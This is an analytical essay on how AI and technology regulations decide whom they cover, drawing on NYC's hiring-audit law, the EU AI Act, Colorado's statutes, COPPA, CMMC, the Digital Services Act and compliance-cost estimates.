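In July 2023 New York City became the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Under Local Law 144, an employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" must have an independent auditor test it every year, post a summary of the results online and tell candidates about the tool. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

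The auditor compares how the tool treats people of different sexes and races:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group

If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the impact ratio for women is 0.8. American agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 makes employers publish the ratio but sets no minimum.

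The law covers a tool only if an employer uses it to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines that phrase to mean that the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives the output more weight than any other single factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's.

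Two employers can therefore buy the same software and have different duties. Suppose one gives the software's rating 40% of the weight and an interview and references 30% each, while the other weights all three equally. Only the first has duties under the law.

However, a factor with the same weight as the others can still have more influence on the result. If the software's ratings range from 20 to 90 while interviewers and referees give almost everyone between 60 and 70, the software's rating can move an applicant's average by 23 points, and the other two ratings together can move it by less than 7. The software's ratings would largely determine who got the job, but the law still wouldn't apply to the employer.

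### Why silence proves nothing

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students check 391 employers for the required postings in October and November 2023. The students searched as job seekers would, for up to 30 minutes per employer. Most of the employers had recently hired Cornell graduates.

| | Employers | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With New York City jobs open | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
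| Without New York City jobs open | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

These percentages are not compliance rates, because nobody knows how many of the employers used a covered tool. If 20 of the 267 employers with open jobs did, 14 posted audits would mean a compliance rate of 70%, but if 200 did, the rate would be 7%.

An employer that posted nothing might not use such a tool, might never have heard of the law, or might have decided that its tool didn't "substantially assist" anyone. It might also have emailed its notices or put its audit where the students couldn't find it. Wright and colleagues call this situation, in which an outsider can count the employers that comply but not the ones that don't, "null compliance."

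The researchers also wrote to the employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One of the others said it used such tools elsewhere but not for New York City jobs. The replies do not show how many of those 23 employers were wrong.

Employers also have a reason to hide a bad result. A fine of $1,500 a day comes to at most $547,500 a year, and a discrimination lawsuit that relies on the published ratio could cost far more. Only nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market score below that, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. The published ratios are therefore a poor guide to hiring tools in general.

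A longer search had similar results. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published up to November 2024 and found 116. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, according to an industry report. Much of that software would probably fall outside the city's definition, so the gap does not show how many companies are evading the rule.

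Even a published ratio can mislead, because it leaves out applicants who don't state their sex or race. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, for a ratio of 0.9. It also selects 10 of 40 applicants who didn't state their sex. If all 40 were women, the true ratio would be 0.79. Gerchick and colleagues found that such missing data could often hide a ratio below 0.8.

### The Comptroller's audit of enforcement

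A regulator with access to an employer's records could find out whether New York City's AI hiring law applies, but the city's agency mostly waited for complaints. The New York State Comptroller examined the agency's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and judged it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% of the calls never reached the agency.

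The agency had also reviewed the posted audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. The consultants Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that these concerned matters such as audit quality and auditor independence.

All 32 companies came from researchers' lists of employers that had already posted audits. The result is good evidence that the city checked posted audits badly. It doesn't cover employers that posted no audit, and any that avoided the trigger would be in that group.

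The small number of complaints is not reassuring either, because applicants can't see how much weight an employer gives to a score. The city replied that it had no evidence of widespread non-compliance. According to Timko and Schmidt, it agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full, but declined to study why so few people complain or to set up a way to find violations without a complaint. Wright and colleagues write that the law gives the agency no power to investigate proactively, but the Comptroller found that it could and rarely did.

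The agency has since become more aggressive under a new commissioner, with more money and staff. *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, advises companies to inventory their hiring tools now.

Better enforcement would catch employers that misdescribe how they hire, but not those that actually give software a secondary role. Fisher Phillips' *New York lawmakers aim to close loopholes* points out that an employer whose managers play the main role in a decision can correctly say that the law doesn't cover it. An employer can sometimes avoid this trigger just by changing a weight in a spreadsheet, which costs far less than a yearly audit. Bills in the state legislature would have closed this gap.

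### The EU's high-risk list

The EU's AI Act puts more of the judgement on the company that makes the system, and asks for it before the system goes on sale. A system can be high-risk in two ways. It can be part of a product that EU safety law already regulates, such as a lift or a medical device, or it can have a purpose listed in Annex III of the Act. That list covers eight areas:

- biometrics
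- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- essential services, including credit and public benefits
- law enforcement
- migration and border control
- courts and elections

Article 6(3) exempts a system on the Annex III list if it poses no significant risk of harm. To qualify, the system must do one of four things: perform a narrow procedural task, improve work that a person has already finished, flag departures from past decisions for a person to review, or prepare material for someone else's assessment. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate, for example, their performance at work. Software that ranks job applicants is therefore high-risk in the EU no matter how little weight an employer gives its rankings.

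A maker that claims an exemption must write down its reasons and show them to regulators on request. Employers in New York City don't have to do this, so inspectors there have no such document to request.

Two German studies tried to sort real systems using these rules. The first, appliedAI's *AI Act* (2023), comes from an initiative that promotes the use of AI in business. It took 106 systems for ordinary company functions and classified them under the drafts of the Act:

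| Class | Systems | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 1 | 1% |
| High-risk | 19 | 18% |
| Low-risk | 44 | 42% |
| Unclear | 42 | 40% |

The true high-risk share could therefore have been anything from 18% to 58%. Nine of the ten systems for human resources were clearly high-risk and 13 of the 14 for marketing and sales were clearly low-risk, but seven of the ten for accounting and finance were unclear. Some doubts were about where a listed area ends. For example, the law requires banks to look for money laundering, and the drafts did not make clear whether software for this works "on behalf of" the police. Others were about equipment, such as whether software that predicts when a machine will need repair is a safety component of that machine.

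The appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risk Classification Database* notes that this work did not consider the Article 6(3) exemptions. Those exemptions would have moved some systems out of the high-risk class, but applying them requires judging how much a system influences a decision. DIHK, the association of German chambers of commerce, has asked the European Commission to define "material influence" more clearly. Similar wording causes trouble in New York.

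The institute's later study, *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* (2026), used the final text of the Act. It used a language model, followed by legal review, to classify 2,451 uses of AI by 628 German start-ups, and gave each start-up the class of its riskiest use. It could not classify 69 start-ups (11%). Of the remaining 559 start-ups, 142 (25%) were high-risk. Another 147 had only transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine, and 270 were low-risk.

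The institute contrasts the 25% with the Commission's 2021 estimate that 5 to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk. However, the 25% is a share of start-ups, not of applications. The start-ups had about four uses each, and one high-risk use was enough to classify a company as high-risk. If each of the 142 high-risk companies had only one such use, about 6.5% of all uses would be high-risk, which is within the Commission's range. If all their uses were high-risk, the share would be about 25%. The study shows that many start-ups will have to comply, but not that the list covers more applications than the Commission expected.

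Nobody has yet seen how companies behave under the high-risk rules, because the EU has postponed them. Most were due to apply in August 2026. An amendment in force since July moved the date to 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The institute had recommended a delay to give companies time to put technical standards into practice.

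### Colorado's two laws

Colorado's 2024 law was the first comprehensive state law on "high-risk" AI systems, according to Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*. It covered any AI system that made, or was a "substantial factor" in making, a "consequential decision", such as one about a job, a loan or medical care. A factor was substantial if it helped with the decision and could change the outcome. Companies that used such systems would have had to manage the risks and take steps to prevent discrimination.

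The law never took effect. A presidential order singled it out as excessive in December 2025, and in April 2026 the AI developer xAI sued to overturn it with the support of the US Justice Department (Holland & Knight, 2026). *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court blocked enforcement on 27 April, about two months before the law's start date. On 14 May the governor signed a replacement, which applies from 1 January 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026).

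The new trigger, in the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), covers technology that processes personal data and "materially influences" a consequential decision in one of seven areas: education, employment, housing, finance, insurance, health care and government services. The output must be more than a trivial factor and must actually affect the outcome, for instance by scoring or ranking people. Under the 2024 law, it was enough that the output could have changed the outcome.

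In another way the new trigger is wider, because the technology doesn't have to be AI. A simple formula for scoring borrowers could count, although the law excludes calculators, spell-checkers and tools that only summarise or organise information for a person to review.

The duties shrank more than the trigger did. A company must give notice that it uses the technology, which it can do with a prominent public posting. If a decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to explain the technology's role. The person can then correct wrong data and ask for a human review, which the company must provide as far as is commercially reasonable.

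The explanations should also make violations easier to notice than in New York, because people who lose out will learn that software was involved. But a company that decides its software had no material influence will send no explanation, so the person will know no more than a New York job applicant. Only the state's attorney general can enforce these duties.

The choice of words makes a difference even for a single employer. These are the likely results for four ways of using software to choose among job applicants:

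| Use | New York City | Colorado from 2027 | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A score is the largest of three factors | Covered | Covered | High-risk |
| A score is one of three equal factors | Not covered | Covered | High-risk |
| Software shortens CVs and gives no score | Not covered | Not covered | Probably exempt |
| A recruiter asks a general chatbot for a ranking | Covered if the ranking counts most | Employer probably covered, chatbot's developer not | Employer may take on the maker's duties |

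A hiring tool can fall outside New York's rule if its output has the same weight as other criteria. Colorado and the EU close this gap, while California's rules on automated decisions leave a wider one because they cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human judgement. Rules are hardest to enforce in the case in the last row, whatever the jurisdiction, because the recruiter may leave no record that anyone else can see.

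### When the maker's description decides

Colorado's law exempts a chatbot that answers consumers' questions if nobody markets or intends it for consequential decisions and its terms of use forbid that use. A developer can therefore affect its own legal position through the terms it writes. The EU's list also depends on a system's intended purpose. Gowling WLG's *Commission publishes draft guidelines on identifying high risk AI systems* reports that under the Commission's draft guidelines, a maker must state that purpose and keep it consistent across all its materials.

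American medical-device law has used this kind of trigger for decades. Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a product is a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. A sleep-analysis app is a device if its maker offers it to detect sleep apnoea, and it may need clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before sale. An app running the same code is generally not a device if its maker offers it to help people build better bedtime habits, because Congress excluded software for a healthy lifestyle in 2016. A general chatbot that its developer doesn't offer for diagnosis usually isn't a device either, even if many people ask it about their symptoms.

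The FDA doesn't always accept a maker's description of its product, and can also look at the product's design and how the company sells it. In July 2025 it sent a warning letter to Whoop, which makes a fitness band, about a feature that estimated blood pressure. Whoop called it a wellness feature, but the FDA replied that estimating blood pressure is inherently connected to diagnosing high blood pressure. The agency relaxed its guidance in January 2026, so some features like this can count as wellness products if their makers don't offer them for diagnosis.

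A trigger based on intended use is easy to check, since a regulator can start by reading the advertising. A company that wants to avoid the rule also has to stop making its most valuable claims about the product. But if customers already know what the product can do, the company loses little by dropping those claims, and people keep using the product the same way.

### Unlisted uses and dangers that come before use

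Rules triggered by use are well suited to addressing discrimination and error in familiar settings, whatever the model's age or size. They don't go out of date as computing gets cheaper, and the employer or bank that has to comply knows more about the setting than the developer does. The main risk of covering too much is that a vague list of covered decisions will extend to trivial ones, as critics said of Texas's HB 1709.

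These rules focus on listed decisions, such as who gets a job or a loan. They do much less about other dangers, such as someone using a model to break into a company's network. Lawmakers can lengthen the list, but they usually do so only after noticing a problem. The European Commission can add new uses within the eight areas of Annex III, but a ninth area would need new legislation. Hacking is already a crime, and people who commit it won't comply with a requirement to assess risks first.

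Rules triggered by use also take effect too late to address dangers that arise in training, such as theft of the model or a learned tendency to deceive people. Colorado's law doesn't treat a company as a developer if it builds a system only for research or internal purposes, and the EU's high-risk duties begin when a maker puts a system on the market or into service.

Supporters of use rules can reply that these rules still influence how developers train their models. Colorado requires the developer of a covered system to tell customers what kinds of data it trained the system on and the system's known limitations. A bank that has to explain why it refuses loans has a reason to reject software that nobody can explain. This pressure works for flaws that show up in loan or hiring decisions, but customers can't ask about a flaw that neither they nor the developer has noticed.

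The EU's experience suggests that a list of uses wasn't enough. The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI systems almost entirely by purpose. During the negotiations, legislators added separate duties for general-purpose models, which have no single purpose to classify.

An activity trigger can still cover work inside a laboratory if lawmakers list the activities that happen there, as California's SB 27 would for AI systems that help build better ones. Developers might then have to judge how much of the research an AI system did if it proposed an experiment and an engineer approved it. New York City employers already judge for themselves how much an AI tool contributes to a hiring decision. Under SB 27, independent evaluators would at least check the developers' figures, whereas a New York City employer that considers itself exempt doesn't have to tell anyone.

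## Case records of rules triggered by customers and users

Customer triggers depend on who buys a product, whether its users are especially vulnerable, or how many users it has. These facts ought to be easier to establish than how much weight an employer gives to a hiring score. The evidence comes mostly from settlements, court cases and official reviews. It shows how people get around these rules better than how often they do, because it covers only the cases that someone noticed.

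### Checking who the customer is

Banks must identify their customers and, if a customer is a company, its owners. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed similar "know your customer" rules for cloud providers, which rent out computing power. As Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Proposed Requirements to Mitigate Risks Posed by Malicious Use* explains, American providers and their foreign resellers would have had to run programmes to identify customers. Providers would also have had to tell the department when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. Americans would have faced some checks too, because a provider can't tell which customers are foreign without asking all of them.

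AGORA's entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, based on a March 2025 copy, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted. By then, President Trump had revoked the 2023 executive order on which the rule's AI training provisions were based.

The department has since pursued the same aim through export controls. In January 2025 it issued a rule, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, telling cloud providers to treat some requests to train powerful models for foreign-headquartered companies as a red flag. It rescinded the rule in May 2025 and issued guidance in its place. According to Kirkland & Ellis (2025), the guidance concerns training that could support military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction in China and certain other countries. A provider may need a licence if it knows its support will help train a model for a company based there. Morrison Foerster's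 *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* warns that ignoring a red flag could expose the provider to enforcement.

The red flags weaken the incentive not to ask. They do less about a customer who gives a plausible false answer.

### Shell companies, resellers and false accounts

A shell company exists on paper and does no business of its own, so it can hide the real customer. For *Global Shell Games* (2012), Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as consultants and sent more than 7,400 emails to firms around the world that set up companies for clients. Under international standards, these firms should identify their clients. Of the firms that replied, 48% didn't ask for proper identification and 22% asked for no identity documents. State fees for registering an American company are at most about $500, a tiny fraction of the cost of training a large model.

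Chip exporters face stricter guidance. According to a commentary from Fudan University, they are expected to confirm where a buyer's money comes from, trace the buyer's ultimate owner and check that the buyer was in business before October 2022, when the restrictions began. Any company founded since then would fail the last check, whether it is a shell company or an honest start-up.

People also hide their identities to use finished models. Mahmood told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese developers had created fraudulent accounts to distil American models, in breach of the American companies' terms of service. Those companies compete with the Chinese developers, but the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) says federal investigators made a similar finding and also found networks of proxies.

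Criminals have used intermediaries as well. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) says the agency attributed the attackers' lower costs largely to hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". An API lets other software use a model. The agency didn't say how many attacks involved resellers.

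When someone resells access illicitly, the account holder in the developer's records may have passed every check. The developer would have to monitor the account's activity to notice anything wrong, and a rule requiring this would depend on activity as well as identity. Someone who downloads an open model doesn't need an account.

### When the government is the buyer

A government can set conditions for its own suppliers without regulating the rest of the market. Since 2017, the Pentagon has required contractors to follow a federal security standard if they handle "controlled unclassified information", which is sensitive but not classified, such as some technical data about weapons. The trigger therefore combines a customer with a kind of data.

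For years contractors mostly reported their own compliance. CSIS's *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base* cites a 2022 review in which the Pentagon's inspector general examined ten research contractors and found all ten in violation. With a sample this small, the result would be consistent with a true violation rate as low as about 74%, even if the inspectors had picked the contractors at random.

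The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) was meant to replace trust with evidence:

| Level | Contractors covered | How they prove compliance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Those with basic, non-public information about a federal contract | Self-assessment |
| 2 | Those with controlled unclassified information | Self-assessment or, for more sensitive work, an outside assessor |
| 3 | Those on high-priority programmes that face sophisticated attackers | Government assessment |

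Fenwick's *A Contractor’s Primer on New DoD Cybersecurity Certification Requirements* notes that the rules apply to subcontractors at every tier but exempt commercial off-the-shelf items. A similar exemption in an AI rule could exclude most general chatbots, since developers sell governments much the same models they sell to everyone else.

Estimates of the cost differ widely:

| Source of estimate | Type of assessment | Cost per company |
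|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | Self-assessment, larger company | $40,691 every three years |
| Pentagon | Outside assessment, small company | About $102,000 |
| Small Business Administration | Self-assessment, small company | About $388,600 |
| Small Business Administration | Outside assessment, small company | About $593,800 |

The first figure comes from Greenberg Traurig's *Recapping CMMC Level 2 Considerations for Government Contractors* (2025), the second from CSIS and the last two from the SBA (2026), the federal agency for small businesses. The Pentagon leaves out the cost of installing security controls because it says contractors should have installed them years ago, while the SBA's figures cover total compliance. If the estimates for outside assessment are otherwise comparable, more than four-fifths of the SBA's figure is for security that the older rule already required. A company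 that had obeyed that rule would pay much less than one that had falsely claimed to obey it.

The certification also spread beyond the companies it was designed for. The Pentagon expected most small businesses to need only Level 1, but large contractors increasingly demanded Level 2 from small subcontractors that had no sensitive information, in case they received some later. Officials added to the problem by marking information inconsistently, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026).

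There were also too few assessors. The SBA says more than 120,000 small businesses would have had to comply, while CSIS counts 633 certified assessors in late 2025. If half of those businesses had needed an outside assessment, there would have been about 95 businesses per assessor every three years. Because assessors work in teams, each would have had to take part in more than 95 assessments. Audits of frontier developers wouldn't face a queue like that, because there are only a dozen or so companies to audit.

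On 13 July 2026, the Pentagon suspended the outside assessments, most of which were due to begin four months later. SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026) reports that officials were concerned about costs to small businesses of more than $7 billion. More than half of some 1,100 responses to a later consultation supported the pause, though most respondents to such consultations are the ones who would have to pay. By late October, the Pentagon's task force had outlined short- and medium-term changes, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

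The security standard still applies, and the Pentagon's chief information officer has kept the self-assessments. McGuireWoods points out in *DoW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements, Launches 60-Day Review* (2026) that a contractor that reports falsely can also face a fraud case under the False Claims Act. Still, a contractor can mislead the Pentagon more easily without an on-site assessor.

A company can legitimately avoid the rule by giving up defence work. It then receives no new military information, which reduces the danger, but the Pentagon loses a supplier. The SBA says many small firms had left defence work or were considering leaving.

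AI suppliers may soon have to give the federal government ownership of any model fine-tuned on its data, under a draft purchasing clause described in Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA Contractors*.

### Chinese models in federal contract work

Several American politicians want to use the government's buying power against Chinese AI models. Their proposals cover different groups:

- The No Adversarial AI Act, a 2025 bill described by PYMNTS, would stop federal agencies from buying or using models from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea.
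- A 2025 Senate bill published by Senator Bill Cassidy's office (2025) would stop contractors from using DeepSeek's application on federal contracts, with case-by-case waivers.
- Senator Tom Cotton called in July 2026 for a ban covering agencies and contractors, according to Semafor's *Republican urges Trump administration to ban Chinese AI for contractors*.
- In November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two House committees recommended barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure.

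The chairmen had investigated why companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash use Chinese models. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House* that their 12 recommendations also include an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. They would need such a list because, according to their report, someone can download a model, adapt it, rename it and pass it into other products without disclosing where it came from.

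The wording of Cassidy's bill might exclude some products built on DeepSeek's models. The bill covers DeepSeek's application and successors "developed or provided by High Flyer", DeepSeek's parent, or by companies that High Flyer owns. If an American firm downloaded a DeepSeek model, fine-tuned it and sold it under a new name, a contractor could argue that High Flyer neither developed nor provided the product.

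A ban of this kind protects the government's own data and systems, but it doesn't stop anyone else from using a dangerous model. The House report describes a new open model from the Chinese company Zhipu that, according to an American developer, could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Keeping the model out of federal contracts wouldn't stop an attacker from downloading it.

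### Children and the advantage of not knowing

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), which the US Congress passed in 1998, requires covered online services to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information from a child under 13. It applies if a service is "directed to children" or if its operator has "actual knowledge" that a particular user is under 13.

To judge whether a service is directed to children, the FTC looks at its subject matter, characters, music, advertising and audience. A cartoon counting game clearly qualifies. A general video site doesn't, even if millions of children use it, so its duties depend on what the operator knows about its users' ages. An operator that never asks for birth dates may owe no duties, but one that asks may learn that it has 10,000 users under 13 and owes duties to all of them.

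In its case against YouTube, the FTC alleged that the company had promoted its popularity with children to the toy makers Mattel and Hasbro, while telling an advertising company that it had no users under 13 and that its channels didn't need to comply with COPPA, the children's online privacy law. Google settled for $170 million in 2019. The FTC could prove that YouTube knew children used the site because the sales pitches were in writing, which a more careful company would avoid.

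After the settlement, YouTube required creators to label videos made for children and stopped showing personalised advertising on them. Johnson, Lin and colleagues (2023) found in *COPPAcalypse?* that children's channels then produced 13% less content and shifted towards other audiences. Some of that shift may have reduced the tracking of children, as the law intended, but children also had less to watch. Other creators kept making videos for children but did not label them as such. In 2025 Disney agreed to pay $10 million over allegations that it had failed to mark some children's videos as made for children, which allowed personalised advertising on them.

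A wider test suggests that labels alone don't secure compliance. In 2018 Reyes and colleagues tested 5,855 free Android apps that developers had listed as suitable for families, and found that most potentially violated COPPA, mainly because of third-party software built into them. These developers had openly accepted that children were their audience, so the problem was compliance with COPPA rather than whether it applied.

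### Companion chatbots

States have begun to apply similar triggers to chatbots that people treat as friends or partners. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs across many conversations. Operators must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also tell the user that the chatbot is an AI, remind them every three hours to take a break, and take steps to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images.

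New York's law, which took effect in November 2025, protects both adults and children, so an operator gains nothing by not knowing a user's age. Its definition is easier to design around. A system counts as an AI companion only if it does all three of the following: remembers past conversations to personalise new ones, asks unprompted questions about emotions, and keeps up a dialogue on personal matters. A developer could therefore avoid the law by removing only the unprompted questions. That might make the chatbot a little less absorbing, but a lonely user could still confide in it every night.

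Knowledge is also harder to define when software estimates users' ages. OpenAI said in September 2025 that it was building a system to predict whether ChatGPT users are under 18. Suppose a chatbot has 10 million users, of whom 1 million are minors, and its software flags 90% of the minors and 5% of the adults as under 18. It would flag 900,000 minors and 450,000 adults, and miss 100,000 minors. One in three flagged users would be an adult, so a court would have to decide whether a flag means the operator "knows" that a user is a minor.

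From January 2027, another California law, AB 1043, will require operating system makers to ask for a user's age when someone sets up a device and to pass an age range on to apps. A developer that receives the age range legally counts as knowing it. But the law doesn't require anyone to check the age, so a child who sets up a phone alone can enter a false one.

### Counting to 45 million

The strictest tier of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) covers platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users, about a tenth of the EU's population. Services publish their own user figures every six months, averaged over the previous six months. The AI Act's user criterion for general-purpose models is far lower, at 10,000 business users.

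Anyone who sees a platform's content counts as a user, even without an account. To count as a user of a search engine, a person must submit a query and see results. Services should count people instead of devices where they can, which may decide whether the rules cover them. If 60 million devices visit a site, and 20 million people use two each while everyone else uses one, the site has 40 million users.

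The fashion retailer Zalando reported about 83 million monthly users but argued that only 31 million counted under the EU's Digital Services Act, because the law concerns content from outsiders and Zalando sells many of the goods on its site itself. It based the lower figure on outside sellers' share of sales. The EU's General Court rejected the argument in September 2025, ruling that the European Commission could count everyone because Zalando couldn't show which users had seen only its own products.

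A week later the same court ruled against the Commission in cases brought by Meta and TikTok, which had challenged supervision fees that depended on user numbers. The court held that the Commission had used the wrong legal procedure to set its method for counting users. The ruling did not change the companies' other duties.

A service can also leave the top tier. The Commission removed the adult site Stripchat in 2025 after its user numbers stayed below 45 million for a year. Because of that waiting period, a service can't leave the tier by turning users away for a month or two.

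### ChatGPT's status

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" under the Digital Services Act. According to *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, the three services had each declared at least 45 million users. ChatGPT has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties, which include assessing and reducing risks to minors, elections and users' mental well-being.

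OpenAI could hardly have avoided this designation by shedding users. It reported about 159.1 million a month (Southern, 2026, *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*), so it would have had to turn away more than 114 million people to fall below the 45 million threshold.

But the count covers only ChatGPT's search function. In *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) note that search users are a fraction of ChatGPT's European audience, since ordinary chat doesn't always search the web. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service", and its decision doesn't appear to separate the functions. Vermeulen and Lemoine think chat may qualify as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess, but this is unsettled. A companion chatbot that never searched the web could have 100 million European users without being a search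 engine.

The process was also slow for a technology that spreads this quickly. OpenAI had already reported 120.4 million monthly search users for the six months to September 2025. The duties will begin about 15 months after that period ended, even though the figure was far above the threshold and no outsider had to estimate it.

### Dangerous models with few users

The number of users is a reasonable guide to danger when each user adds a similar small risk. If a chatbot seriously worsens the mental health of one user in 100,000 each year, it harms 450 people a year if it has 45 million users and 10 if it has a million. A legislature could sensibly regulate larger services first.

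The number of users is a poor guide to risk when one user can do enormous damage. If a model can help someone build a biological weapon, it matters little whether a thousand other people use it or a hundred million. A small group of attackers could also use a model that is unpopular, expensive or available only to download.

The strongest models can have fewer users because they are dangerous. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release in spring 2026 because of its hacking abilities. A threshold of 45 million users would therefore not have covered it, but would have covered weaker, publicly available chatbots.

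Identity checks work better when a developer admits only a few dozen organisations, because it can examine each one closely. The checks are then a safety measure that some other trigger has to require. They also can't stop a thief who takes a copy of the model.

Customer triggers of every kind also miss models that a developer uses only internally, which California's SB 53 covers through its compute threshold.

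## Estimates of compliance cost

Governments often estimate what a rule will cost before they adopt it. Most of these estimates multiply three numbers:

cost = companies covered × hours of work for each × hourly wage

The California Privacy Protection Agency (2024) used this method to estimate the cost of a proposed rule requiring apps to include a link to the company's privacy policy. It started with 52,326 businesses and assumed that 43% had apps, that 65% of those lacked the link, and that each of these would need half an hour of a software developer's time at $91.14 an hour. The total came to about $666,000.

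Wage figures come from official statistics, but the hours are usually a matter of judgement. Analysts ask companies and consultants how long the work takes, or scale up from a similar rule. The people who know the work best often want a lighter rule, which gives them a reason to overestimate. Industry surveys of American banks, for example, put the cost of the Dodd-Frank duties at several times what the banks' own behaviour implied. Regulators have the opposite incentive, because a rule is easier to adopt when its estimated cost is low.

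The trigger determines the number of companies covered, which is the first number in the formula, so doubling it doubles the estimate. The formula doesn't include the cost of delaying or abandoning a product, or what exempt companies spend finding out that they are exempt.

### The EU's high-risk systems

The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document Impact Assessment* (2021) accompanied the first draft of the AI Act. The Commission's internal review board rejected an early version before approving a revised one. The European Commission's *Impact assessment / Proposal for a Regulation laying down requirements for Artificial Intelligence* gives these costs:

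| Task | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Meeting the requirements | €6,000–7,000 per system, once |
| Human oversight by the company using the system | €5,000–8,000 per system, every year |
| Verifying compliance | €3,000–7,500 per system, once |
| Auditing a quality-management system | €1,000–2,000 a day |

The European Commission put the total cost of compliance at between €100 million and €500 million.

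A quality-management system is a company's set of written procedures for designing, testing and correcting its products. The Commission's supporting study estimated that a new one would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and about €71,400 a year to maintain. The Commission left this out of its estimate of the cost per system. Commission staff said that including it would be misleading because most companies making AI systems already had such procedures, according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021).

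The cost to a small company depends heavily on whether it already has a quality-management system. Meeting the requirements and verifying compliance would cost €9,000 to €14,500 for one high-risk system. If the company also needed a new quality-management system, the total cost would be at least €202,000. A maker of medical devices probably has one already, but a start-up that sells hiring software may not.

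A study by the Center for Data Innovation, published by its parent think tank, ITIF (2021), estimated that a small business with one high-risk system could pay up to €400,000 in compliance costs. ITIF's donors include technology companies.

The two sides also disagreed about the total cost. The supporting study's 17% figure applied to a system that had to meet every requirement, and most AI systems would not be high-risk. DataGuidance's *EU* nonetheless summarised the study under a headline saying that compliance would cost 17% of total AI investment. CEPS (2021), the Brussels think tank that wrote the study with two consultancies, said it had assumed that only 10% of systems would bear the cost. It accused the Center of applying the highest figure to all AI investment, without subtracting work that companies would do anyway.

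Suppose companies invest €10 billion in AI. Applying 17% to all of it gives €1.7 billion. Applying 17% to only the 10% that is high-risk gives €170 million. If companies would have done half of that work without the law, the extra cost is €85 million, so the same study could support totals that differ by a factor of 20.

The Center predicted compliance costs of more than €10 billion a year by 2025, a figure that a Commission official told Tech Monitor was largely overstated. CEPS was right that the main duties didn't apply to all AI, but its 10% figure for the share they did apply to was also an assumption. Voss (2022), a member of the European Parliament, questioned that figure in *Request to review the Impact Assessment of the AI Act* and asked for a substitute assessment. If the true share were 18%, the low end of appliedAI's later range, the cost would be almost twice the study's figure,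 and at 58%, the high end, it would be nearly six times as much.

No comparably clear figure exists for what the 2026 amendments save. When the Commission proposed them in November 2025, it said its whole digital package, which also changed rules on data, privacy and cybersecurity, would save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. It justified postponing the high-risk duties for AI by arguing that late technical standards and guidance could significantly raise compliance costs. A postponement saves companies money while it lasts, but the same systems come under the rules afterwards.

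### California's automated-decision rules

California's regulator changed the trigger while writing its rules on automated decision-making technology that processes personal information, and it estimated the cost under each trigger. Businesses must tell people before using the technology on them, let them opt out in many cases, and explain on request how it reached a decision about them. The rules took effect in January 2026, and businesses have until January 2027 to comply with these requirements.

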